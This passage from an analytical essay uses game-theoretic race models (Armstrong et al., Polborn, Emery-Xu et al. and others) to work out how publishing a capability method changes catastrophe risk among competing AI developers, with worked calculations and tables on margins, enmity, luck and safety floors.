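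In the 2016 model, every bit of precaution adds some safety, so any loss of lead adds some risk. In the six-month case, by contrast, half of the control work might be worth nothing. If so, a publication that cut the lead from ten months to eight would do no harm, because the leader could still finish the work, and neither would one that cut it from four months to two, because the leader could not have finished anyway. Only a publication that cut the lead from above six months to below it would do harm, and that harm would be very large. On this argument, anyone who believes the lead is already too short for the necessary work has little reason to protect what remains of it.

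Bostrom also gives reasons in favour of openness. It reduces the chance that one developer becomes powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and preventing this was one of the stated motives for founding OpenAI. Openness also lets outsiders examine the most advanced systems, and they may help more with safety than with capability. A developer gets frequent, objective feedback on its system's capability but much less on its safety, so it can more easily deceive itself about safety. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety because it benefits everybody.

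A habit of openness could also help by working as a promise to share. Developers who expect to benefit from AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety, which in the 2016 model means lower enmity. But Bostrom points out that information released long before the final stage of the race will probably have spread by then anyway, so a project gives up little by publishing now and could become secretive later. A project that keeps that option open has not promised anything, so its rivals have no reason to slow down.

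He tentatively concludes that the answer depends on what one values. Openness about science and code has an important drawback for somebody who mainly wants to reduce the risk of extinction, because it removes the option to slow down. A close race is easier to defend if people alive today take priority, since it may spread the benefits more widely. Openness about safety techniques seems good to him on either view, provided it does not reveal too much else. The paper does not estimate how much any of these effects matters, so it does not settle whether the researcher should publish, but it implies that the answer changes as the decisive stage approaches.

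### More rivals

A publication can bring new developers into the race as well as helping existing ones catch up. Bostrom illustrates this in a footnote with a model he calls too simple to be realistic, in which publishing ideas reduces the advantage of large projects and gives small ones a real chance. Building the AI takes several key ideas, and each researcher finds each idea at some fixed rate. Suppose a lone researcher has about a 10 percent chance of finding any given idea in time, and a team of ten has a 63 percent chance. If five ideas are needed and nobody publishes, the team is about 13,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If four of the five are already in the literature, the team is less than seven times as likely to complete the set.

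In the 2016 model, more rivals mean more risk on average. With µ and e both at 1 and all capabilities known, the average disaster risk is 0.67 for two developers, 0.75 for three, 0.80 for four and 0.83 for five. The number of developers affects risk only through the margin between the top two, which tends to shrink as more capabilities are drawn from the same range.

A newcomer matters only if it reaches the top two. If a third developer joins two others and its capability comes from the same range, it has a one-in-three chance of ranking last and changing nothing. A sixth developer has a two-in-three chance of finishing outside the top two. A start-up working from a published recipe probably misses the top two more often than that, so the averages exaggerate the danger of a paper whose main effect is to create many small laboratories.

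Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception in which extra developers make the race safer. It arises when each developer knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two developers and 1.3 percent for five. Only developers with low capability take risks in that version of the game, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are more developers.

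In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety, which raises the probability that AGI causes a disaster if it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained to her school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm that stays out suffers from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

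The effect of extra resources also depends on that critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk of disaster when the number of firms is above the threshold. When there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety because firms spend some of them on it, as UChicago Harris reports. A published method that gets more out of the same computing power resembles extra resources. By this reasoning, a paper that helps every firm could make AGI earlier and safer in a concentrated industry, but would make it earlier and more dangerous in a crowded one. The result concerns resources per firm, so it fits a paper that helps everyone better than one that helps only the follower.

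*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by that study's third author, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. It models equally capable players who each decide how far to restrain a risky technology. Less restraint improves a player's chance of winning, but a catastrophe happens if the least restrained technology crosses an unknown threshold. In the model, one developer alone is fairly careful. Two are much more reckless, but adding a third or a fourth makes them less reckless, because a small gain in strength is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field.

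Polborn says that risk is highest with two developers when the prize is small relative to the catastrophe. By his formula, the gain from winning must be smaller than the loss from a catastrophe, both measured against losing safely. In the terms of the 2016 model, that is an enmity below 0.5. At enmities between 0.5 and about 0.83, three developers are riskier than two, and risk starts to fall with the fourth.

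*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* supports the more common view, that more rivals mean more risk. In its main calibration, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The share of its computing power that each laboratory puts into capability research rises from 11 percent with two laboratories to 50 percent with three and 95 percent with four.

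These models disagree largely because their assumptions differ about how much of the danger from its own haste a developer considers. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the others creates all the additional danger and suffers all of it if things go wrong, so adding players does not weaken the deterrent. In the calibrated model, each laboratory contributes an equal share of the industry's total hazard, so a laboratory that speeds up adds half of the extra hazard when there are two laboratories and a quarter when there are four. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, research shares can fall as laboratories join, although total risk still rises in the cases calculated. Whether more rivals are dangerous therefore depends on whether one reckless system is enough to ruin everybody or the danger builds up across all of them, and the models rest on assumptions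 about this that have no evidence behind them.

A paper can narrow the margin or add rivals, depending on what it helps developers do. A paper on getting more out of a very large training run helps developers that can already afford one. A paper that makes a good model cheap to train may bring in new developers without helping the follower much. The first kind of paper clearly raises risk in the 2016 model, while the second kind's effect on risk depends on which of these models is closest to the truth.

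### Faster progress for everyone

Raising every developer's capability by the same amount has no effect in the 2016 model, because the model covers how developers compare with one another but not when the race ends. In reality, a paper that brings powerful AI forward also shortens the time available for safety research. Bostrom argues that this leaves safety research worse off, because it tends to be open already and so gains less than capability research from more openness. However, he considers the effect weak because he does not expect a modest increase in openness to change the pace much. An earlier arrival would also bring benefits sooner and might prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic.

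*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In its calibrated model, this period lasts 18 months with three competing laboratories, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a paper shortened the period by a month by making everyone's research more productive, and the laboratories kept their research shares the same, the model's figures imply that the probability would rise to about 77 percent.

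Laboratories might change their research shares, though. In this model a better method raises the pace just as a larger research share does, and each laboratory has already chosen the pace it prefers given what its rivals are doing. It would therefore respond to the paper by cutting its research until the pace returned to its earlier level, and the paper would add no risk. This happens only because, in the model, fear of catastrophe stops the laboratories from going faster. If a shortage of money or chips is holding them back instead, as seems more likely, a more productive method does speed them up.

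The same study estimates how much of the haste comes from competing for a prize. A rule that set the same research share for all three laboratories, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent. Competing laboratories go faster because being early improves their chance of the prize, and because each counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between competition and the joint rule if it is done before the second cause is removed, but only 39 percent if it is done after, because each cause magnifies the other. The average is 65 percent. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the three figures fall to 69, 20 and 44 percent.

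So the contest probably matters a great deal, but its effect can't be reduced to a single number. It is also the part of the problem that publication could in principle remove. If every laboratory published every capability finding at once, none could get ahead, and in the model all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. According to the study, real releases fall short of this because they come with a delay, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published.

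This is compatible with the 2016 model, where developers with identical capabilities take no precautions and disaster is certain, because the two models allow different kinds of shortcut. In the calibrated model, each laboratory spends a fixed 5 percent of its computing power on safety, so it can get ahead only through research, and full publication makes that impossible. In the 2016 model, a developer can always get ahead by dropping precautions, even when discoveries are shared. Universal openness would therefore weaken the motive to do capability research quickly, but not the motive to release a system before testing it properly. A single paper by an outside researcher would not weaken either motive, because the laboratories' other secrets would still be worth having.

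*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines that second motive. Two equally advanced firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. If only one releases now and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market afterwards. In the model, both firms are more likely to release too early when this first-mover advantage is large, and also when their technologies are similar. If similar technologies are used and one system is safe, the other probably is too, so each firm expects a competitor later and has more to gain from being early.

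Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, an unsafe release costs the firm 4.5 times what a safe one earns, testing is perfect, and the future counts as much as the present. The first firm to release a safe system keeps 65 percent of the market. An immediate release loses, on average, 0.10 times what a safe release earns in the first period. If the two technologies are unrelated, the advantage of going first is worth 0.096, less than that loss, so each firm waits if it expects the other to wait. If the technologies share all their flaws, the advantage is worth 0.12, more than the loss, so each firm releases immediately whatever the other does. These illustrative values satisfy the conditions that Choi and colleagues derive.

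Publishing a method that both firms then adopt could have this effect, even though the margin between them stays at zero. Bostrom also expected openness to make systems more alike and therefore more likely to fail in the same way. But when testing is poor, similarity can also delay release, because a firm may prefer to wait and see what happens to its rival's customers. Choi and colleagues find cases in which fewer firms release early than would maximize the firms' joint profit, though some of that waiting might be good for everyone else.

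### What would have happened without the paper

All these calculations compare a world in which followers have the method with one in which they never get it. In practice, withholding a method usually only delays followers, who may discover it themselves, hire somebody who knows it or hear about it at a conference. Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread. Rivals produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

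In the running example, suppose the follower is equally likely to find the method in any given month and would take a year on average. If the decisive stage of the race is two years away, the chance that the follower would still lack the method by then without publication is only about 14 percent. The expected loss from publishing is 14 percent of 0.2, or about 0.03. If the decisive stage is three months away, the follower would probably still lack the method, and the expected loss is about 0.16, roughly six times as large. This calculation assumes that getting the method early gives the follower no lasting advantage. If the follower uses the extra time to make further discoveries that build on the method, the loss from early publication is larger.

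The researcher has some evidence about how hard the method is to find. The leader found it and so did a university researcher, presumably with far less money, which suggests that a well-funded follower could find it too. But the leader has had it for a year and no follower has caught up, unless one has also kept quiet. Knowing whether others are working on the problem would also help. If three groups are about to publish the same idea, withholding one paper achieves almost nothing, and the researcher loses the credit.

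Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort, and that firms do original research partly to keep the skills they need to absorb the work of others. A follower therefore gains less from a paper if it lacks experienced engineers or enough computing power to try the method at scale. Working code helps followers more than a description does, because they have less to reconstruct.

### Leads measured in months

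A researcher applying the 2016 model would also need to know the current margin. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026) reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's index of AI capabilities for roughly a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead of any model, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If those figures reflect the real distance between developers, no leader since GPT-4 has had the six months that Bostrom's example requires.

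Changes in first place on a capability index may not reflect changes in the race between developers. A model can lose first place to a newer model from the same company, which leaves the company's lead intact. The index also ranks models that people outside the company can test, while the race depends on what each developer has internally. The length of a lead also varies with the method of measuring it. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals and two models rarely have exactly the same score. An analyst can compare the trailing model with the next stronger or the next weaker one on the frontier, or fit a smooth curve to each side, and each choice gives a different number of months.

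Even a perfect measurement of the lead in months is not enough to calculate the margin, Δ, which also depends on how long full precautions would take. In the 2016 model, full precautions reduce a developer's capability by one unit, so if progress is steady, Δ is the lead divided by the time those precautions would take. With a three-month lead, Δ is 0.5 if full precautions take six months, 0.3 if they take ten, and 0.25 if they take a year. At an enmity of 1, the corresponding risks are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.75. The risk is zero if full precautions take three months or less.

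If full precautions take six months, the researcher's paper would shorten the leader's three-month lead by 1.2 months. In this calculation, it would be just as bad if safety work took ten months instead of six, even though nobody would have gained any capability. To judge whether losing 1.2 months is too much, the researcher would need an estimate of how long it takes to make a frontier system safe, which a capability index does not provide.

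## Caution as a response to rivals and caution as a fixed trait

A developer can be careful in two senses. It may take precautions because its lead is large enough to allow them, and drop some when a rival comes close, or it may take them whatever its rivals do. The difference would matter if the researcher could choose who read the paper, since careful developers would seem the natural choice.

Observing a developer while it is ahead doesn't reveal whether its caution is a fixed trait or a response to rivals. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use because of safety concerns, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later matched its capabilities. A company that would have withheld the model in any circumstances would have acted this way, but so would one that withheld it only because its lead gave it time.

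In the 2016 model, developers are cautious only in response to rivals, so the model alone cannot justify weighting a spillover by the recipient's character. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out the case of unequal enmity or consider developers with fixed standards. The results below come from changing their assumptions and solving the game again, with enmity set to 1 unless stated otherwise.

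### Rivals that mind losing to different degrees

When enmity varies, the leader's safety is its lead, Δ, divided by the follower's enmity, and the leader's own enmity has no effect. Even a leader that hardly minds losing prefers to win at that level of safety, since the follower could overtake it only by being less safe by Δ.

With three or more developers, each rival sets a limit on the leader's safety, equal to its distance behind the leader divided by its enmity, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose the leader is at 1.2, the follower at 0.7 with an enmity of 0.4, and a third developer at 0.4 with an enmity of 1. The follower would let the leader take full precautions, but the third developer would undercut any safety level above 0.8, so the risk is 0.2. A paper that lifts the follower by 0.2 raises the risk to 0.25, while one that lifts the third developer by the same amount raises it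 to 0.4. When everyone's enmity was the same, the third-ranked developer did not affect the risk.

In this version of the model, the choice of recipient matters because laboratories differ in how much they mind losing, not because they differ in how careful they are. A careless laboratory that would be content to see the leader succeed is a safer recipient than a careful one that would do anything to win.

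Polborn reaches a harsher result. In his model the least restrained system determines the danger, so a player that restrains itself more than its rival lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All players therefore choose the same level of restraint, even if they value victory differently, and the range of possible levels depends only on the valuation of the player who values victory most. In an example with two players, the odds of winning depend on the cube of each player's technological strength, and risk rises at a constant rate as restraint loosens. If each player values victory at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, Polborn's formula gives a risk of about 7 percent in the least dangerous equilibrium. If one player instead values victory as much as what it would lose in a catastrophe, that risk is 33 percent. The more cautious player loosens its restraints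 just as far, so its caution does not affect the outcome.

### A floor under the follower

Now suppose the follower will not let its safety level fall below some floor, f. To overtake a leader with a safety level of s₁, it needs a level below s₁ − Δ, which is impossible if s₁ − Δ is no higher than f. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ + f or Δ/e, whichever is larger, up to the same limit of 1 as before.

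With a floor of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.9 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.7 at a margin of 0.3. The researcher's paper therefore raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3, whereas without the floor it would have raised it from 0.5 to 0.7. The follower's principles make the race much safer, but the paper still adds 0.2 to the risk, so its spillover weight is still 1. The paper does less harm only if the floor is very high. It adds 0.1 with a floor of 0.6 and nothing with a floor of 0.7, because the leader can then take full precautions at either margin.

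At lower levels of enmity, a low floor may not affect the safest equilibrium. With enmity at 0.5 and the margin at 0.3, the follower's safety level in that equilibrium is already 0.3, so a floor of 0.2 doesn't change it. The floor does rule out some of the more dangerous equilibria, so the leader's safety lies between 0.5 and 0.6 instead of between 0.3 and 0.6.

The follower's safety floor reduces risk only if the leader believes in it, and the leader never sees it tested, because the follower loses and builds nothing. If the leader ignores a real floor, it takes fewer precautions than it could. Trusting a floor that doesn't exist is worse. With a margin of 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.9, and the follower would overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.4. The risk would be 0.6, compared with 0.5 if the leader had assumed there was no floor.

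One careful rival also gives little protection if another has no minimum level of caution. If a third developer at 0.4 would drop every precaution, the leader can maintain a caution level of only 0.8 before publication, not 0.9. A paper that raises both rivals by 0.2 then increases the risk from 0.2 to 0.4. The third developer limits the leader's caution even though it is still well behind the careful follower.

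### A leader that will not bend

If the leader's caution is fixed, publishing research can reduce the risk, because the follower would win anyway and, with more capability, has to cut less safety to do so. For example, if the leader keeps its safety level at F = 0.9 however close the follower is, the follower can overtake it with a safety level just below F − Δ. At a margin of Δ = 0.5, that level is just under 0.4, so the risk is about 0.6. If publication narrows the margin to 0.3, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the risk falls by 0.2 to about 0.4.

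A little help for the leader raises the risk in this case. If the leader gains 0.2, the margin grows to 0.7, the follower has to cut its safety to just under 0.2 to overtake, and the risk rises to 0.8. Once the margin reaches 0.9, the follower cannot overtake and the risk drops to 0.1. The drop is sudden because the higher score always wins.

The reversal also depends on the follower's enmity, because a follower undercuts only when the margin is below eF. At an enmity of 0.5, that threshold is 0.45, so the follower lets the leader win at a margin of 0.5, and the risk is 0.1. At a margin of 0.3 the follower overtakes, which raises the risk to 0.4 and makes publication harmful again. At an enmity of 0.25, the follower doesn't overtake at either margin, and publication has no effect.

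A leader might instead have a minimum safety level and adjust to rivals only above that minimum. Suppose the leader's minimum is 0.4 and the follower has none. At a margin of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so its minimum makes no difference. At a margin of 0.3, it would have to drop to 0.3 to stay ahead, and it refuses. The follower then wins with a safety level just under 0.1, and the risk is about 0.9. If both developers had the same minimum, the follower could not go below 0.4, so the leader could stay ahead at 0.7 and the risk would be 0.3.

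| Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk at margin 0.5 | Risk at margin 0.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds | Responds | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Responds | Never below 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Never below 0.4 | Responds | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Never below 0.4 | Never below 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Always 0.9 | Responds | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Always 0.9 | Never below 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
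| Always 0.9 | Always 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

### Who wins, and how the winner behaves

Behind these different results are two channels through which a publication can affect risk. If p is the probability that the leader wins, s₁ its safety level and s₂ the follower's, the disaster risk is

p(1 − s₁) + (1 − p)(1 − s₂).

A paper can change p, which determines who wins, or the safety levels, which describe how the winner behaves. In the 2016 model the leader always wins, so a paper can change only how the leader behaves. When the leader always chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the follower responds freely, the follower wins at both margins, and the whole effect comes from the follower taking more care.

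If neither developer responds to the other, publishing a paper changes the risk only if it changes the winner. In the last row of the table, publication replaces a winner with caution 0.9 with one at 0.5, which adds 0.4 to the risk. If the follower always chose 0.8, it would still lose after publication, and the risk would stay at 0.1. A lift of more than 0.4 would put this follower in front, but would add only 0.1 to the risk. In this case the researcher is right to consider the recipient's character, because it affects both how likely the recipient is to win and how much damage its victory would do. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* includes developers of this type, some that always comply with safety precautions and some that never do.

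The channels can also work against each other. If the leader's caution is always 0.9 and the follower's never falls below 0.4, replacing the leader with a follower at that minimum would add 0.5 to the risk. But when the lead is smaller, the follower can win with caution just under 0.6, which cuts the increase to about 0.3.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that the least cautious actor will determine the outcome, which is mainly a concern about who wins. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. In the calculation above, an unbending leader does lose its place, but its effect on safety depends on the margin. The winner's safety is F − Δ, whereas a responsive leader would choose Δ. With F at 0.9, the unbending leader makes the race safer at margins below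 0.45 and more dangerous between 0.45 and 0.9. At a margin of 0.3, the risk is 0.4 with an unbending leader and 0.7 with a responsive one.

In other models too, one developer's caution can make its rivals more careful. If one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, according to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A rival can become more careful and still undercut the leader. For example, at a margin of 0.3, a leader that raises its fixed safety level from 0.7 to 0.9 still loses the race, but the follower's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

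Rivals may respond only weakly to one laboratory's caution. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if one of the three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two cut their research shares only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, a much smaller reduction than the common rule achieves. A small cut by one laboratory has no effect on its rivals in this calibration, and if the prize for winning were smaller, they would respond by speeding up.

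### Whether any developer's caution is fixed

A leader with a fixed standard is constantly tempted to lower it. After the researcher publishes, the leader at 0.9 loses to a follower just under 0.6, and it could win the race back by lowering its safety very slightly. That would start the series of cuts, each too small to look like abandoning a principle, that ends with the leader at 0.3.

The companies' statements suggest that they do take such steps. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Even the earlier promise may not have been fixed. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagree about whether Anthropic had ever committed to pausing alone,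 which makes it hard for a rival to rely on the promise.

Financial commitments also make it harder for companies to slow down. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and argues that capital on this scale will prevent companies from slowing down. An experiment gives some support for treating caution as a response to rivals rather than a fixed trait. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' measured risk preferences did not significantly predict their unsafe choices once the analysis accounted for their position in the race and earlier events. However, the participants were playing a simplified game, and the analysis was exploratory.

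Still, a developer can give up some precautions under pressure and keep others. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes precautions that Anthropic promises to take regardless of what competitors do, including a set level of protection once a model reaches the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Such a developer resembles the leader in the table that never goes below 0.4 but responds to rivals above that. This arrangement is good if the follower has a similar minimum, but potentially bad if it does not.

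A promise to stay safer than one's rivals is much weaker than a fixed minimum. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but would keep its own safeguards more protective. The leader in the 2016 model always meets that condition, even when the follower takes no precautions and the leader's own level of precaution has fallen to 0.3. OpenAI also promised to check that any adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and this is the part of its promise that could act as a minimum.

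Unlike a company's promise, a law can bind both the leader and the follower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and mentions internal practices that go further. However, the framework depends on legal thresholds for computing power, which OpenAI's own policy does not use. A paper that showed how to train powerful models with less computing power could therefore help developers that the legal requirements don't cover.

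The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers several of the leading developers but is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord requires safety audits but does not limit speed. This matters because, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories respond to a safety requirement by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from half to three quarters. Requiring every laboratory to raise the share it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent would still lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, but the probability would fall further without that response.

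A limit on risk itself would be harder to get around in this way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines such a limit, based on an AI Futures Project proposal to cap each company's contribution to existential risk at 1 percent a month, enforced by outside assessors. A laboratory that would otherwise exceed the cap slows just enough to stay under it and moves the computing power it saves into safety research. If the cap applied only to the leader, a rival could still overtake it.

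Liability can provide a minimum level of caution about ordinary accidents, since a company that pays for the damage has a reason to prevent it even in a close race. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition itself should produce considerable spending on safety for many types of accident, but that AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks. Liability is also weakest for catastrophic risks, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and a disaster that harms everyone might leave no court to order payment.

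That leaves conviction, for which Polborn offers a historical case. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, learned in 1942 that an atomic bomb might make the oceans or the atmosphere explode. He later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. He then set a limit of about three in a million on the probability, the calculations came out slightly below it, and the project continued. Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" that anyone could have known the probability so precisely, and suggests that 1 percent might have been a more realistic estimate. A developer can thus keep its standard fixed and still give in to pressure from a rival, by judging too generously whether it meets the standard.

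## Races that luck can decide and margins that are not known

In the calculations so far, the developer with the higher score was sure to win, and everybody knew how far apart the developers were. In real races, a weaker team can hit on the right idea first, and laboratories keep their unreleased systems secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the 2016 model to cover both luck and secrecy, in an article published online in 2023 and in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024. In their version, two states race for a dangerous military technology, but capability, safety and enmity work as before.

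### How luck enters the race

A developer's score is still its capability minus its safety level. If the leader's score exceeds the follower's by d, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is *decisiveness*, which measures how reliably the better performer wins. When the scores differ by 0.1, the developer in front wins 55 percent of the time if m is 2, 73 percent if m is 10 and 99 percent if m is 50. At an m of zero the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit it becomes the 2016 model.

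Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while researchers are still searching a wide space of ideas, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. By that reasoning, the AI race would be fairly decisive if developers are mainly applying more computing power to known methods, but not if they are waiting for a conceptual breakthrough. Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is.

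Luck weakens the incentive to cut corners. Suppose two equal developers both take full precautions, enmity is 1, and one of them considers lowering its safety level to 0.9. If m is 10, doing so raises its chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent and its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.66. If m is 2, its chance of winning rises only to 55 percent, which doesn't make up for the extra danger, so its expected payoff falls slightly, to 0.495.

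The same comparison gives the equilibrium. Keep enmity at 1, so that only a safe win is worth anything, and let P be the leader's chance of winning. A small cut in the leader's safety level raises P by mP(1 − P) times the size of the cut, and each extra win is worth s₁. But the leader would have won with probability P anyway, and the cut makes those wins more dangerous. Gain and loss balance when

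s₁ = 1 / (m(1 − P)).

The same reasoning gives s₂ = 1 / (mP) for the follower, and neither level can exceed 1. A developer that is likely to win takes more precautions because it has more to lose from a dangerous victory and less room to improve its chance of winning. If m is 10, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning chooses a safety level of 0.5, and its follower chooses 0.125.

P depends in turn on both safety levels, so the two conditions have to hold together. Only one pair of safety levels satisfies both, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found no general formula for it. At an enmity of 1 the problem does shrink to a single equation. If z is m times the difference in scores, and neither developer is at full safety, then

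z + exp(z) − exp(−z) = mΔ,

and the disaster risk is 1 − (exp(z) + exp(−z))/m.

### The researcher's paper in a race with luck

The effect of a publication that narrows the margin from 0.5 to 0.3 follows from Emery-Xu and colleagues' conditions, although the researchers do not consider this case. The table gives the solutions at an enmity of 1, with the 2016 model in the last row.

| Decisiveness (m) | Risk at margin 0.5 | Risk at margin 0.3 | Risk at a tie | Added by the publication |
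|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0 | −0.020 |
| 3 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.333 | +0.051 |
| 5 | 0.472 | 0.552 | 0.600 | +0.079 |
| 10 | 0.585 | 0.711 | 0.800 | +0.126 |
| 20 | 0.592 | 0.756 | 0.900 | +0.164 |
| No luck | 0.500 | 0.700 | 1.000 | +0.200 |

At a decisiveness of 10, the publication still raises the risk by 0.126, about a third less than in the 2016 model. The leader's safety level falls from 0.49 to 0.35, while the follower's rises from 0.13 to 0.14. The leader's chance of winning drops from 80 to 71 percent. Most of the added risk (0.109) comes from changes in how carefully the two behave, and the rest comes from the less careful follower winning more often.

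The harm also depends on the starting margin. In the 2016 model at this enmity, the follower's spillover weight is 1 at any margin below 1. With m at 10, it is 0.71 at a margin of 0.5, 0.54 at 0.3, 0.22 at 0.1 and zero at a tie. Closing the last 0.2 of the gap adds only about 0.04 to the risk, because the leader and follower behave more alike as they draw level, and the follower's growing care offsets more of the leader's growing carelessness. So one more paper that helps the runner-up does the most harm by this route when the leader is clearly ahead, and adds little risk when the leading laboratories are already nearly level, however dangerous the race is.

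At a decisiveness of 2 and a margin of 0.5, publication lowers the risk instead of raising it. The leader takes full precautions both before and after publication, so all the danger comes from the follower's AI. The follower starts with a safety level of 0.78 because it needs to catch up, and after publication it can raise that level to 0.86. It also wins more often, 42 percent of the time instead of 36, but the extra care outweighs this and the risk falls from 0.078 to 0.058. At a tie, both developers take full precautions. The benefit is small, and at margins above about 0.73, helping the follower slightly raises the risk even at this decisiveness. The researcher's paper switches from harmful to helpful at an m of about 2.3.

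With milder rivalry, the publication still raises the risk, from 0.15 to 0.41 when m is 10 and enmity is 0.5. In the 2016 model, the risk would have risen from 0 to 0.40. With luck included, the wider margin no longer guarantees safety, but losing that margin adds less risk.

In most columns of the table, risk rises as races become more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues generally find the same, and they prove it for races in which capabilities are hidden. For known capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher when m is infinite than when it is close to zero. In their simulations of that case, risk rises sharply and then declines mildly once m passes about 20. Risk also rises and then falls in the column for a margin of 0.5, from 0.592 at an m of 20 to 0.5 with no luck at all. It is higher with a little luck than with none because the leader cuts its precautions slightly to guard against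 an upset, which sometimes happens anyway.

A publication could also change m. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with clarity about how research effort turns into success, which good papers can provide. Suppose a paper leaves the margin at 0.5 but shows which of several approaches works, and m rises from 5 to 10. The risk then rises from 0.47 to 0.58, almost as large an increase as the narrowing of the margin causes at an m of 10. On this account, a negative result that rules out an approach could also be dangerous, even if it helps every developer equally. A paper that opens up a new line of research and makes it less clear who will win could make the race safer.

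Roussel and colleagues use a similar win probability for two states that choose between pausing and racing. They find that certainty encourages racing. Doubling their uncertainty parameter from 0.1 to 0.2, which is equivalent to halving m from 10 to 5, widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. They describe the parameter as uncertainty about whether superintelligent AI is possible at all. That description doesn't fit the model well, because one state always wins unless there is a catastrophe. A chance that neither succeeds would change the payoffs in other ways.

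### Developers that cannot see each other

Armstrong and colleagues left luck out of the two versions of their model in which capabilities are hidden. In the no-information version, developers do not know anyone's capability, including their own. In the private-information version, each developer knows only its own.

Take the no-information version with two developers. They have nothing to distinguish them, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, so a small cut in safety of size ε raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s. On the other side, the developer would have won half of all races anyway, and those wins become more dangerous by ε. The two effects balance when

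s = µ/(2e),

or at full safety if that is more than 1. With n developers the 2 becomes an n. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real state of AI research, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower limit on what competitors know.

With private information, a developer can adjust its precautions to its own capability, x. Suppose everybody follows a rule of the form s = x/a. One extra unit of capability then raises a rival's score by 1 − 1/a, so a cut of ε is enough to overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − 1/a) more capable. The chance of meeting such a rival is that amount divided by µ, and beating it is worth e × s. The cost is that the developer's existing wins, which it has with probability x/µ, become more dangerous by ε. Setting gain equal to cost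 gives a = 1 + e, so

s = x/(1 + e),

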